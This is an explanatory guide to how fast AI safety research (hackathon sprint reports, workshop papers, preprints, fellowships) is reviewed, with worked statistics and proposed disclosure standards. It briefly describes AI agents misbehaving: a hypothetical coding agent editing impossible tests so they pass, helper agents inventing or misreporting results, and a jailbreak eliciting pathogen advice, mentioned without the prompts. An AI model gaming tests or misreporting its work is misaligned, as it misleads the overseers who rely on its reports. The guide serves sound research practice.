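# Review and disclosure standards for fast AI safety research

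## What fast safety papers are and what usually checks research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for weaknesses in their safeguards, build tools to monitor AI agents, and try to work out what happens inside neural networks. They publish much of this work before anyone outside the team has checked it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them from peer-reviewed outlets, and warned that focusing on peer-reviewed work left out a significant part of the field. Safety researchers often post on a preprint server first, and some communities hold their main discussions on web forums.

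Peer review is the usual check on research. People who did not write a paper read it, suggest improvements, and advise an editor or a conference on whether to publish it. A paper can be right without peer review or wrong despite it, so readers learn more from knowing which checks the paper has had and what those checks could find.

### The formats

A sprint report is written during a research event lasting a few days, often called a hackathon. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. Teams get three days to produce a short write-up, with any code and data they have, and a panel of judges scores the entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The scores rank the entries against each other to decide who wins prizes and who is invited to continue, so an entry can win because the others are weak.

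Some of those invitations lead to a fellowship paper, which a researcher writes over a longer period with a mentor and a programme's support. Apart Research, which runs sprints, moves promising teams through a second stage and then a fellowship, aiming for peer-reviewed publication.

A workshop paper is a short paper accepted by a one-day or two-day meeting, usually one attached to a larger conference. NeurIPS, one of the biggest machine-learning conferences, hosts dozens of these meetings. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops as a place for work in progress. It suggests a submission date of 29 August, requires decisions by 29 September, and asks organisers to recruit enough reviewers for three reviews per paper. All NeurIPS workshop papers are "non-archival", meaning that they do not appear in the conference proceedings and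 the authors can later publish the same work elsewhere.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. Forum posts appear on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers respond in the comments. Technical reports come from AI companies or from outside evaluators who test the companies' models, and the organisation that writes a report decides when it is ready.

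| Format | Typical production time | Who checks it before release | Formal publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint report | A few days | Event judges, who score it against other entries | No |
| Workshop paper | Weeks to months, plus about a month of review | Usually two or three outside reviewers | Usually not |
| Fellowship paper | Usually some months | Mentors and programme staff | Only if a conference or journal accepts it |
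| Preprint | Anything from days to years; public soon after the authors finish | Nobody, beyond the server's basic screening | No |
| Forum post | Hours to weeks | Nobody, or friends of the author; readers comment afterwards | No |
| Technical report | Weeks to months | Colleagues, sometimes invited outsiders | No, unless a venue later accepts it |

The times are approximate because only the sprint has a fixed length. The rows also overlap. One project can begin as a sprint report, become a workshop paper, go online as a preprint and end up at a conference. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows this, since neither a preprint nor a non-archival workshop version bars a paper from the main conference. The versions are hard to tell apart by appearance. AI-Native Academia (2026), a NeurIPS workshop on the use of AI in academic work, takes papers of up to nine pages, the same limit the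 main conference sets for a submission's main text.

### What peer review catches and what gets past it

At a large conference, authors submit a paper without their names on it. Several reviewers write reports on it, the authors reply, and an area chair (a senior researcher who handles a batch of submissions) recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. At NeurIPS, authors may answer the reviews but may not revise the paper during the discussion, so reviewers judge the original submission.

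Review is well suited to catching faults that are visible in the paper itself. A reviewer can see that the methods section omits how many times a test was run, and one who knows the literature will notice that a new safety filter wasn't compared with the obvious existing one. Overclaiming is often visible too, as when the title refers to language models in general but the experiments cover one small model. The organisers of the Alignment journal, a planned venue for the field, reprint a good example of such a review from a 2025 conference. Rif Saurous, reviewing a theory of how general abilities emerge as models grow, pointed out that nothing in the theory learns and that it was still unclear which parameter values were reasonable.

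Reviewers also miss many errors that are visible in the paper itself. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal invited 607 reviewers to assess three trial reports into which researchers had inserted nine major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 on average. *Keep calm and carry on* breaks the result down by paper and gives a highest average of about three.

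Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on the language model GPT-5 and ran it over 2,500 papers that three leading machine learning venues had already reviewed and published. They told it to look only for objective mistakes, such as a faulty formula or a table that contradicts the text. The checker flagged 4.7 per paper on average. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might change how a reader interprets the results. These counts include some false alarms and miss some real mistakes. When the researchers checked 316 flagged items by hand, 263 were real mistakes, and when they planted 90 errors, the checker found only 60% of them.

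Other faults can't be seen in a paper's text. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, give the example of code that trains a model on its test data. The paper then reports an excellent score and its description of the method reads well, so somebody has to open the code to find the fault. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, and it tells reviewers that they need not read supplementary material. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One of them commented on a possible error that an AI system had found in a paper's code, saying that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out".

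In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an AI agent try to reproduce 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X 2026 conference. Humans vetted each complaint before it went to the papers' authors. The auditors raised 20 issues across ten of the papers, including missing implementations and code that did not match the text, so more than a quarter of the papers had passed review with a problem that could be found by checking the code. The authors responded, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues. Of the 133 initial checks, 85 did not succeed, but in 68 of those the auditors asked nothing of the authors, since a run can fail merely because the data are private or the full experiment takes too long.

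Fabricated data are even harder to detect, because invented numbers can look plausible. The best-known figures come from medicine. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them. Ordinary reviewers see the summary table, not the patient-level data. The 44% figure can't be assumed to hold for AI safety, where no comparable audit seems to exist, but the editors' method of examining the underlying data also applies there.

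Conference reviewers have neither the time nor the computing power to repeat experiments, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), so venues in effect take the reported numbers on trust. Later readers rarely repeat the experiments either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers (alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their limitations. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but even the upper end of Navaie's confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is below 28%.

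AI review tools are changing some of what review can catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93. This looks far better than the medical reviewers' record, though the errors were different and Litvak did not count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting facts from a paper. A safety team makes the same kind of omission when it runs five versions of a test and reports only one.

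### Why the field publishes fast

AI companies replace their leading models within months, and many safety results concern a single model. Suppose a team finds in April 2026 that a style of prompt defeats a model's safeguards, and submits the result to NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) schedule reviews from 29 May to 25 June and the area chairs' first assessments for July, and the conference meets in December. By then the company may have withdrawn the model, and the people who could have used the warning may have switched to its successor. Traditional journals generally take longer.

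Policy decisions also follow their own schedule. A legislature that votes on AI rules in the autumn will use the evidence available then, and if careful researchers have published nothing, it will hear from other people. This is the best argument for speed, but it is also a reason for caution, because a legislature can act on a preprint whose main number is wrong.

Reviewers are also in short supply. Bianchi and colleagues report that ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. A paper that waits for review will therefore go to an overloaded reviewer who, on the evidence above, will probably miss most of its serious errors.

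Some reasons for publishing quickly have more to do with authors' interests than with safety. A public preprint records when a team had an idea, which matters if a rival team is close to the same one. Apart Research uses its weekend events to find talent, so a sprint report is partly a job application. Both motives give authors a reason to finish a paper, though neither makes its results false.

Fast publication offers public comment in place of review. The Alignment journal organisers, who have a new venue to promote, find that comment on forums and preprints is quick and sometimes deep, but that all but the most popular work often gets no expert reading. Popularity is a poor guide to which work most needs checking, since a dull measurement may end up in a government briefing without any qualified person having read it.

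### Three separate questions

People who complain about fast papers tend to confuse three questions: whether the result is right, whether the authors were free to report a different one, and whether the result is safe to publish. A paper can do well on any of these and badly on the others. The following examples are invented.

A team tests a monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage and reports that it stops 80% of attempts. In 100 of the team's 200 attempts, the software crashed before the monitor could act, and the script counted every crash as a success. The monitor caught 60 of the other 100, so the true rate is 60%. Nobody outside the team influenced the work, and publishing it endangers no one directly. A second person reading the script might have found the error in an afternoon.

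Another team compares how often two companies' chatbots refuse dangerous requests. One company supplied free computing credits and early access to its model, under an agreement that lets it veto publication. Its chatbot does better. Every figure may be correct, but a reader cannot tell whether the paper would have been published if the other chatbot had done better. The company is a sponsor, meaning anyone who gives a project money, prizes, computing credits, staff time or special access to a model. The authors have a conflict of interest, which is a tie that gives an author, reviewer or judge a reason to prefer one result over another. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of dishonesty.

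A third team, with no sponsor and well-tested code, finds a set of prompts that reliably gets a widely used chatbot to give hazardous advice about pathogens, and plans to print all of them in an appendix. The appendix would create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Accurate results make this risk worse, because prompts that didn't work would be harmless. The project is also dual-use research, meaning its results can be used both to protect people and to cause serious harm, since the chatbot's developer could use the same prompts to repair its safeguards.

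Conference review deals mainly with the first of these questions. At NeurIPS, authors leave acknowledgements out of the anonymous submission and add their funding statement to the final version, so reviewers recommend acceptance without seeing who funded the work. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, and in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds. If the authors posted a preprint in the spring, the appendix will have been public for months by then.

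## Producing a paper in a weekend or a few weeks

The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon took place from Friday 24 to Sunday 26 April 2026, online and in London, Berlin and San Francisco. More than 550 people signed up and teams submitted more than 85 projects, according to the programme of CyberBio26, a workshop on the security of biological data and laboratories. The event had four tracks, all sponsored: screening orders for synthetic DNA, early warning of pandemics, software for biosecurity work, and the security of benchtop machines that print DNA.

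Teams that kept to the timetable had twenty hours to pick a question, run an experiment and write it up, which is less than "three days" suggests. Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* gave hours of 10am to 8pm on Saturday and Sunday for the San Francisco site. According to Apart Research, the Berlin site opened on Friday evening and closed earlier on the other two days, for the same total. Some people also work through the night.

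### Choosing a question

A team can repeat a published result or try for a new one. Repeating a result gives the team a known answer to compare with. If a paper reports that a model refuses 90% of a set of dangerous requests and the team measures 60%, it knows early in the weekend to look for a bug. Replications are also scarce, as Navaie found. But novelty is one of the judges' four criteria, so a straight replication loses marks there. A failed replication is also hard to interpret after a weekend, because the most likely explanation is often a mistake by the newcomers. A new result could be more valuable, but the team has no published number to check it against.

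A sensible compromise between replication and new work is to reproduce one published number and then change one thing, such as the model or the language. The team finds out early if the reproduction fails, and the change makes the work new enough to submit.

Teams also have to decide whether they are building a tool or trying to find something out. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, 2026), the organisers' account of two sites at a June sprint, reports that many participants arrived with an "industry MVP mindset" and expected to ship something. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest working version of a product. The organisers noticed the problem during a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, and mentors steered the teams towards research questions. The events' own vocabulary may encourage this mindset, since Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues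 call the April entries "research MVPs".

A demonstration of a DNA screening tool shows that the tool runs, but its makers can't say that it works well until someone studies how many dangerous orders it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. For an institution with no screening software, the tool may still be worth more than the study. SplitScreen, one of the three overall winners in April, focused on measurement, with a benchmark for detecting customers who disguise a DNA order by splitting it up.

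It helps to choose a research question before the weekend starts. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) describes how the organiser of the Bogotá site at the June sprint asked every applicant to name a problem and a first approach that would fit into a weekend. The organiser advises others that the answer predicts the quality of a submission better than credentials do. Bogotá won 4 of the sprint's 13 awards with 11 of its 216 entries, but it also accepted only about 60 of 179 applicants and had mentors on hand all weekend, so nobody knows how much the application question contributed.

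### Forming a team

Working alone saves a lot of discussion, and one of Bogotá's two winning projects had a single author, while the other had three. But a solo author has no teammate to check the scoring script, and a sprint offers few other chances to catch a mistake in it. A team of two risks losing half its members partway through. In Bogotá, 33 people turned up on Friday and 24 were still working on Sunday.

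Mixed expertise matters more in biosecurity than in most safety topics. Apart's announcement, Kamil's *AIxBio Hackathon*, told readers they needed no biosecurity experience, which widens the pool of participants but makes it easy to form a team of four programmers and no biologist. Such a team can build a working screener without knowing which sequences it should flag. A team of biologists without a programmer is probably in a better position than it used to be, because an AI agent can write much of the code, and broken code often produces an error message, while a wrong biological assumption usually doesn't.

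Participants who don't know each other need a way to find teammates. The Bogotá organiser never published a list of who was coming or what they wanted to build. Team formation on Friday was confusing, and one strong participant dropped out partly because he couldn't identify people to work with. Scripps Research, a biomedical institute, handled this better at its own three-day hackathon, which began on 29 May. Project leads sent in proposals beforehand, stating the data they would use, the skills they needed and what a successful three-day result would look like. Teams were scheduled to outline their projects within an hour of the welcome. The drawback is that most people work on somebody else's idea, though a newcomer may prefer that.

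### Running the experiment

The choice of model often depends on money. Apart Research wrote in November 2025 that its partners give each hackathon team $400 of computing. The Bogotá site secured none, so participants there paid for their own and, when the venue's internet failed, used their own mobile data. A team that tests a commercial model learns about a system that many people use, but the company may change or withdraw it. An open model, which anyone can download, stays the same, and the team can examine its internal workings. Small open models are also cheap to run, but results on them may not carry over to the large systems that people worry about.

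The team must also choose how many models to test. With money for 1,000 responses, it can put 1,000 prompts to one model or 200 to each of five. Testing one model is better if the paper claims that a particular chatbot fails at a certain rate. To claim that a detection method works in general, the team needs to test several models, even though its estimate for each will be rougher.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and fix code from plain-language instructions, now let teams do more in a weekend or a few weeks. An agent can write the script that sends prompts to a model, collect the answers and draw the charts while the team discusses what to test next. Scripps gave participants a 45-minute session on coding agents on the first morning, including how to set up Anthropic's Claude Code.

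*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents get when they carry out a whole research project themselves. The project used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

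The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. Humans stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The problems came mostly from poor judgement. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, close to those the human authors had first tried, but abandoned them after tests on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget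 unspent.

Two papers is a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software reproduced most of the failures, and the experts' objections to hand-picked data apply regardless of who wrote the paper. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

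The result suggests that sprint teams should use the time an agent saves to choose their data and comparisons, though they may be tempted to run more experiments instead. A team can now produce a polished eight-page paper within a weekend without anyone having thought through the question.

### Writing it up

The June sprint asked for reports of four to eight pages. Most people write at the end, and in Bogotá twelve people stayed until five in the morning to finish. Writing a skeleton of the report on Saturday, with empty tables, shows which experiment is missing while there is still time to run it. However, the team may grow attached to the result it expected and fill in the tables accordingly.

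Many weekend experiments fail, and the team then has to decide what to report. A negative result can be useful, but it needs as much care as a positive one. The agent that was looking for a way to detect changed data tried six methods, found that none worked, and wrote that no such method could exist. Its results showed only that those six had failed, and Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the claim "a huge leap".

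AI systems also write quickly, but the agents' prose gives some reason for caution. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged", so much so that it hid what the agent had done. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The supervising agent, which was told to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five, but a person editing AI text at four in the morning may miss such errors.

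### Judging

At the April event, more than 40 judges wrote more than 220 reviews of about 85 projects, which averages about 2.6 reviews per project and 5.5 per judge. The number per project is close to what NeurIPS asks of its workshops. Judges' time is more of a constraint, because if a judge spends 45 minutes on each entry, 5.5 entries take about four hours, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer.

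In 45 minutes, a judge can read a short report, check that the number in the abstract matches the table, and see whether the team compared its method with a baseline and included its code. The judge may also have time to read ten of the model's answers and check whether the team labelled them sensibly. The judge can't rerun the experiment or read a few thousand lines of code that an agent wrote in that time.

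In their published comments on one of the leading projects in Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*, from an earlier event, two judges praise the project's coverage, execution and documentation in a few sentences each. Neither mentions running anything. Many teams get less feedback than this. At a January 2026 sprint on manipulation by AI systems, the organisers said they could not guarantee written feedback to everyone.

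Scores from two or three people also depend on who those people are. Suppose two entries are equally good. One goes to two judges who usually give 4 out of 5, and the other goes to one of them and a colleague who usually gives 2. The averages are 4 and 3. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* describes an earlier Apart sprint whose organisers used a statistical model to adjust for differences between reviewers. The adjustment is rough when each judge has seen only five or six entries, because a judge who gives low marks may have been assigned weak projects.

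Conference reviewers are not much more consistent. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS twice had two committees assess the same papers, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The difference between third and tenth place at a sprint is therefore weak evidence of a difference in quality.

If organisers add up the scores for the four criteria, high marks for novelty and impact can also outweigh a low mark for rigour. An entry with 5 for novelty, 5 for impact, 2 for rigour and 4 for clarity gets 16 points, while a careful replication with 3, 3, 5 and 4 gets 15. Anyone who cites a prizewinning sprint report as evidence would want to see the rigour score separately.

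### From the sprint to a workshop or a fellowship

A weekend project can reach an academic meeting within weeks. More than 500 people took part in the sprint of 9 to 11 January and submitted 70 projects. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that the top projects received invitations to present posters on 26 February at AIMII, a workshop in Paris on AI, manipulation and information integrity.

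AIMII asked ordinary applicants to apply by 10 January, the Saturday of the sprint, and promised them an answer by 17 January. But the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, in *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, told sprint entrants beforehand that top teams would have guaranteed acceptance. The organisers thus offered places before the projects existed, and the sprint's judges decided who got them. Someone who sees the workshop presentation on a CV can't tell from it whether anyone reviewed the work a second time.

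The April event followed the same pattern, with its three winners each getting two minutes to pitch at CyberBio26 before an hour-long poster session. A poster session can be a good check if a knowledgeable visitor asks why the team didn't try the obvious alternative, but it leaves no written record.

After the poster, a team can stop, write a workshop paper or look for a longer programme. Teams usually stop, which is often the right choice. Apart describes dropping people after a sprint as a feature of its system, since they leave with some research experience and the programme can concentrate its support on fewer projects. Those who continue first spend four to six weeks in the Studio, where they turn the weekend's idea into a research proposal. Apart says many recent proposals became NeurIPS workshop papers directly. The fellowship comes next and lasts four to six months.

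By November 2025, Apart had collected 485 sprint reports, and its fellows had 22 peer-reviewed publications, or about one for every 22 reports. The ratio is crude because some teams publish outside the programme and recent projects had not had time to finish, but most sprint reports clearly never become anything else. Prizes don't determine which reports are developed further. Colombian teams won all three Latin American prizes at the June sprint, but Apart picked a Mexican project for its fellowship.

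Other fellowships run for about ten weeks. The current one at MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, runs from 28 September to 4 December 2026 and has a new biosecurity track. EBRC's listing *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* describes a ten-week fellowship on AI and biosecurity that began on 6 July at one of the organisations behind the April hackathon. Pivotal runs a nine-week biodefence fellowship. Each fellow meets weekly with a mentor, gets weekly support from a research manager, and is expected to produce a paper or policy brief by the end.

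Ten weeks at forty hours a week is 400 hours, twenty times the April timetable. The extra time helps most at the start. According to *Applying to MATS*, most fellows work out their project with a mentor in the early weeks, and the first milestone has usually been a proposal or research plan. A fellow can spend two weeks, several times the working hours of a sprint, discovering that a question is bad. There is also time to add a second model, discard the pilot and rerun the experiment properly. But a mentor who suggested the idea may want it to succeed, so regular supervision isn't the same as an independent check.

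Even ten weeks is often too short. MATS extends over 80% of its fellowships by six to twelve months, although the extensions are for career development as well as finishing research.

Sprints also cost far less than fellowships. MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month and budgets $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks before housing and staff. The Bogotá site cost about $310 per report, excluding the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes and judging that Apart covered centrally. A funder could pay for many failed weekend projects for the cost of one fellowship, so sprints are most useful as a cheap way to find the few ideas that deserve ten weeks.

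### Typical faults of hurried work

Hurried papers tend to go wrong in the same few ways, and most of these leave traces in the text.

| Fault | What the team did | How it shows in the text |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Tested a single system, often a small one | The title refers to "language models" but the methods section names one |
| Few prompts | Ran ten or twenty cases | Percentages appear without the counts behind them |
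| Hand-picked cases | Chose or invented the test examples | The paper calls its examples "representative" and doesn't explain how the team chose them |
| No baseline | Never tried a simple or existing method | The results table has a row for the team's method and nothing to compare it with |
| Unchecked AI grader | Let a model mark the answers and took its marks on trust | The paper names the grading model but gives no comparison with human marks |
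| Best run only | Tried several versions and reported the winner | One oddly specific setting appears without a reason, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts |

The papers in the Kirgis study had several of these problems. An AI reviewer complained that one draft's results depended on "n=1 cells", meaning table entries based on a single case. Another review noted that the agent had compared its method with its own weaker versions of existing methods, although the original code was available. A bad baseline like this is harder to spot than a missing one because the table looks complete.

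An unchecked grading model can distort a result more than its error rate suggests. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of questions, and the grader catches all of them but also marks 10% of the harmless answers as harmful, the team will report a rate of nearly 12%. That is about six times the true figure, even though the grader was right about 90% of the time. Kirgis's agents made a related mistake when they both cited the verdict of one of their outside AI reviewers in their final reports. That reviewer was much more lenient than the others and had recommended accepting early drafts.

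Reporting only the best run is the hardest of these faults to detect from outside. A lie detector that does no better than guessing, tested on 20 statements of which half are true, has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right. If the team tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 14 is about 45%. If one does, the paper can report 70% accuracy, and every number in it will be correct. The team may not know this has happened, since a coding agent can quickly test ten versions and return only the one that scored highest.

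## Matching the claims to the evidence before release

The authors can find most of these faults more easily than anyone else, because they have the scripts and raw outputs and remember what they tried. A day or two between finishing a draft and posting it is enough for the most useful checks. Sprint teams rarely have that long before the judging deadline, but they can do the checks before they put the report online or send it to a workshop.

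### Checks that fit into a day or two

The first step is to list the claims. One author goes through the title, abstract, figure captions, conclusion and any draft announcement, and copies every statement a reader might quote into a table. A second column lists the evidence for each statement, such as a results table, a file of outputs or somebody else's paper. An eight-page report might contain fifteen such statements, so this takes an hour or two. Some statements will probably have no evidence listed beside them.

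Someone, ideally a person who didn't write the code, then reruns the main result from a clean copy. They download the code to a machine the team hasn't used for the project and follow only the written instructions. The first attempt may well fail because a file exists only on one laptop or a software library has changed since Saturday. To prevent the second problem, Navaie wants authors to release an "environment specification", a record of the exact software their code needs. If the experiment used a commercial model, new answers will differ somewhat from the old ones. Rescoring the saved answers should still give exactly the published number, and scoring new answers should give a number close to it.

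A rerun can't catch a mistake that the script makes every time. In the invented example of the sabotage monitor, the script counted 100 crashes as successes, so a rerun on a clean machine would return the same false 80%. Reading the raw outputs would expose the mistake at once. Half of the 200 trials were crashes, so a random sample of ten would include at least one crash more than 99.9% of the time.

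*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, includes this kind of reading in one of its example answers. In it, imaginary evaluators first try the test on a few items and read the transcripts for "spurious failures" and for faults in the scoring, instructions or tools.

A small team can read every case behind its headline number and a random sample of the rest. Finding rarer errors takes more reading. If someone reads 30 outputs and finds no wrong label, the grader could still be mislabelling up to about 11% of all outputs, so wrong labels could far outnumber real instances of a behaviour that occurs in 2% of cases. For specialist outputs, the reader also has to know the subject, or a fluent wrong answer will look right.

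Papers should also report failed runs, at least as a short list in an appendix. Navaie wants null and negative results reported alongside the successes. Authors should count crashes separately from negative results. If they tried ten versions of a method and kept the best, they should report that number and test the chosen version again on new cases. The lie detector that got 14 out of 20 right by luck has only a 6% chance of doing that well again.

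For each row of the table with weak evidence or none, the team can run the missing experiment, narrow the claim, label it as a guess or delete it. Narrowing works best when it changes a specific word. For example, replacing "language models" with the name of the one model tested gives the reader more information than adding "may" to every sentence.

### Six cases in fifty

Suppose a sprint team gives a coding agent 50 programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. In six trials, the agent edits the tests so that they pass. The observed rate is 12%, but another 50 trials would probably give a different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the 12% could be through chance alone. If many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

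The Wilson interval suits small counts. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.12 and n is 50, so the centre is 14.7% and the half-width is 9.1 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 6% to 24%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3% to 21%. The simpler formula fails when the team sees no cases, because it gives an interval from zero to zero, as if 50 trials had proved that the behaviour never happens. The Wilson interval for 0 in 50 runs from zero to about 7%.

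Suppose the team also ran an older agent, which edited the tests in 2 of 50 trials, then reran the first agent with a warning in its instructions, and its count fell to 0 of 50.

| Sentence in the draft | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent edited the tests in 6 of 50 trials (12%, 95% interval 6–24%)." | Yes. |
| "The agent sometimes edits tests that it cannot pass honestly." | Yes, for this agent and these tasks. One confirmed case would be enough. |
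| "The agent cheats on about one in eight programming tasks." | No. Every task in the experiment was impossible, and most real tasks aren't. |
| "AI agents cheat when they cannot succeed." | No. The comparison covers two agents on one set of tasks. |
| "The new agent cheats more than the old one." | No. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a 27% chance of a gap at least this wide between two equally prone agents. |
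| "The warning reduces cheating." | Probably. The same test gives a chance of about 3% for 6 against 0. |
| "The warning stops the agent from cheating." | No. The true rate with the warning could still be as high as 7%. |
| "The agent wanted to deceive its users." | No. The team recorded what the agent did to the files and has no evidence about why. |

With 500 trials and 60 cases, the rate is still 12%, but the interval shrinks to between 9.4% and 15.1%. Ten times as many trials make the interval about three times narrower, because its width falls roughly with the square root of the number of trials. The larger experiment would rule out a rate of 20%, which the small one can't. It would add no support for the claims about real tasks, other agents or motives, which need different experiments.

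The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team ran five tasks ten times each and all six cases came from one task, it has learned only that one task in five triggers the behaviour. The interval for that proportion is about 4% to 62%. Running each of those tasks 100 times would give 500 trials but hardly any more knowledge about tasks in general. For the cost of the original 50 runs, the team would learn more by running 50 different tasks once each.

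The interval also doesn't account for grading mistakes. If the team reads the six transcripts and finds that in two of them the agent only fixed a typo in the tests, the count drops to 4 of 50, or 8%, with an interval from 3% to 19%.

### Measuring a model and calling it safe

A team that added "so the agent is safe to release with our warning" would be making a different kind of claim. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) separate descriptive claims, which report a score, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. A claim is normative if researchers use the score in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue that a model should be deployed, that it is above or below a danger threshold, or that a safeguard is adequate. One of the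 paper's sample claims is that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public test set. Under this test, that claim is descriptive on its own but becomes normative if researchers use it to argue for release.

The test is good because readers can apply it to the text without guessing what the authors intended. It also catches the common mistake of following careful results with a final paragraph on what companies can now safely do.

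For papers that make normative claims about the most capable models, Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a claim inventory, which resembles the table of claims above but would be submitted with the paper. For each claim, authors would name the material needed to check it, say how openly they will share that material, and list what remains uncertain. They would also write a scope statement covering the version of the system, the test environment, the parts of the full system that were present, and the known sources of error. In the scope statement for the coding agent, the team would say that it tested one dated version in an isolated environment, without the human review a company might add, and that it doesn't know whether the agent recognised the tasks as a test.

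Their sample inventory, for an imaginary paper on training a model to refuse requests about weapons, has three entries. One is a claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts, with a scope statement disclosing that nobody had estimated the AI judge's error rate. Another gives the refusal rate on a public test set. The last mentions 90 days of use without escalating incidents and is labelled as context, "not a release-justifying warrant". The label is an example of what they call right-scaling, or reducing a conclusion to what the accessible evidence can support. If nobody outside the team can inspect the evidence, even in confidence, the team may mention the result but can't base a safety claim on it.

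The sample also contains a mistake. The second entry states that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The writer didn't catch the error while filling in the form, but a second person reading the entry aloud probably would have.

It is less clear which weekend papers the requirement would cover. A model counts as "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. To stop authors from avoiding the rule by using smaller models, Vishwarupe and colleagues also include any paper that reports an evaluation of strategic deception, self-replication, autonomous hacking or help with weapons of mass destruction, whatever the result. The evaluation rule would therefore cover a sprint report on deception in a small model, but the other rule would not if the report only gave a rate.

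### How much evidence each kind of claim needs

Navaie grades claims by what people will use them for and asks for more evidence for each higher grade. The grades are part of a proposed code of eight principles, including openness, full reporting, outside verification, and guidance on how far to rely on a result.

| Claim tier | What it covers | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Early ideas and hypotheses that say nothing about deployment | Label guesses as guesses, keep a list of uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
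| Research | Experimental results that other researchers will use to decide what to work on | Write the analysis plan in advance, report everything including null results, release what others need to repeat the work |
| Safety | Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure | Get an independent replication or an outside attempt to break the result, publish a report on adversarial testing, audit the uncertainties, account for anything withheld |
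| Deployment-critical | Claims used to justify deployment or a governance decision | Meet all eight principles, barring a documented exception for hazardous information, with code and data kept in a form that others can audit |

Navaie labels these tiers with codes that Vishwarupe and colleagues use for degrees of disclosure. Navaie uses "T3" for a deployment-critical claim, while Vishwarupe and colleagues use it for evidence that no outsider may see, so describing a tier in words is safer than using its code.

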